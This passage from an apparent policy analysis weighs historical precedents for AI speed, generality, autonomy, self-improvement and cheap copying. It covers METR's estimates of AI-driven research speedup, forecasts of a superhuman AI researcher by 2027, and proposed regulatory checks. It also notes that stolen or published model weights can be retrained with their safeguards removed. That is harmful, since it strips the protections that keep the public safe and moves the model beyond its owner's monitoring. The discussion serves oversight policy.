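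Thomas Kwa, also of METR, infers how much the researchers have sped up from the amount of code Anthropic writes. He reasons that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster programming could raise that amount only so far. For a researcher who used to spend half the week programming and half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant programming would at most double the useful code. A bigger rise would suggest that the other work is not such a strict limit, or that some of the code is wasted. Others at METR disagree with him. One reader replied that faster programming lets their team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. If research is similar, it has sped up less than the code figures suggest.

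The AI Futures Project built its new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), largely on METR's estimate. The forecasters calculate that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be by historical standards, which is about the number you get by crediting AI with 80% of METR's extra 0.9. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They place its arrival at roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. One of their methods extends the recent trend in a straight line and gives the second half of 2027. Another keeps only the runs of their computer model that match METR's figure and gives a median of February 2027.

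Agreement among these methods is less reassuring because several of them start from METR's figure, which METR says could be nearer 1.3 or 3. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written by some of the same forecasters, described a very fast path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The forecasters then underestimated the acceleration. Three months before METR's assessment, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November.

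Chip design is therefore only a partial precedent. Software automated the drawing and checking, but people still chose what to try. AI already does some of the choosing, although METR's finding about useless test designs suggests it does this badly. If AI learned to do every step well, the shortage of human researchers would no longer hold back progress. The history of chip design would then be little help in predicting what came next, except in showing that experiments still take computing power.

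Amodei has proposed a speed limit on self-improvement, which would need a measurement that a regulator can check. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that it already has. To judge whether it has, a regulator would need the unredacted evidence, including results from unreleased models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that don't depend on test scores, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. They also propose tracking whether safety research and oversight speed up as much as the rest of AI R&D.

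### Cheap copying under private ownership

A trained model is a set of files. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, takes up about a terabyte, and a fast office connection can copy that much in a little over two hours.

Software, music and encryption have all been easy to copy and valuable to own, so this property of AI has good precedents. Monsanto's soybeans are a more unusual one, because they copied themselves and the company still controlled them through patents and contracts. But a seed company can sue a farmer whose fields it can see, whereas the owner of a file mostly loses control once somebody publishes or steals it.

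Owners also have a smaller lead than their spending suggests. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Many American companies now use Chinese models that anyone can download. Two House committee chairs warned in November 2026 that removing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

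A copied model, unlike a copied song, can do more than the original, because whoever has it can train it further and remove its safeguards. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, which slows some of this down. While a model stays on its owner's servers, governments can treat it as a service that the owner can monitor, correct or withdraw. Once its files are public, governments can act only against the people who misuse them. Reviews of dangerous models therefore have to take place before release and cover theft as well as publication.

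### Verdicts and what would change them

Speed, generality and copying have usable precedents, while autonomous action and self-improvement have only partial ones. These judgments depend on one another because, if AI research keeps accelerating, legislators will have less time to apply even a good precedent, and models may sooner gain abilities they now lack.

| Property | Closest precedent | Verdict | What would change it |
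|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | DNA sequencing, the internet | Usable | AI takes over most working hours within a few years, instead of spreading through workplaces as slowly as electric motors did |
| Generality | Computers | Usable, except for testing | Models judge open-ended work as well as they write code, so that field-by-field rules miss most of what they do |
| Acting alone | Automated trading, employees | Partial | Serious failures per million assignments fall steadily under limits like those in trading, which would make the precedent usable |
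| Building successors | Chip design software | Partial | Progress keeps speeding up at several companies without more computing power, which would leave no precedent; a return to the old rate would make chips a good one |
| Cheap copying | Software | Usable | One person with a copied model does damage that used to take a large organization |
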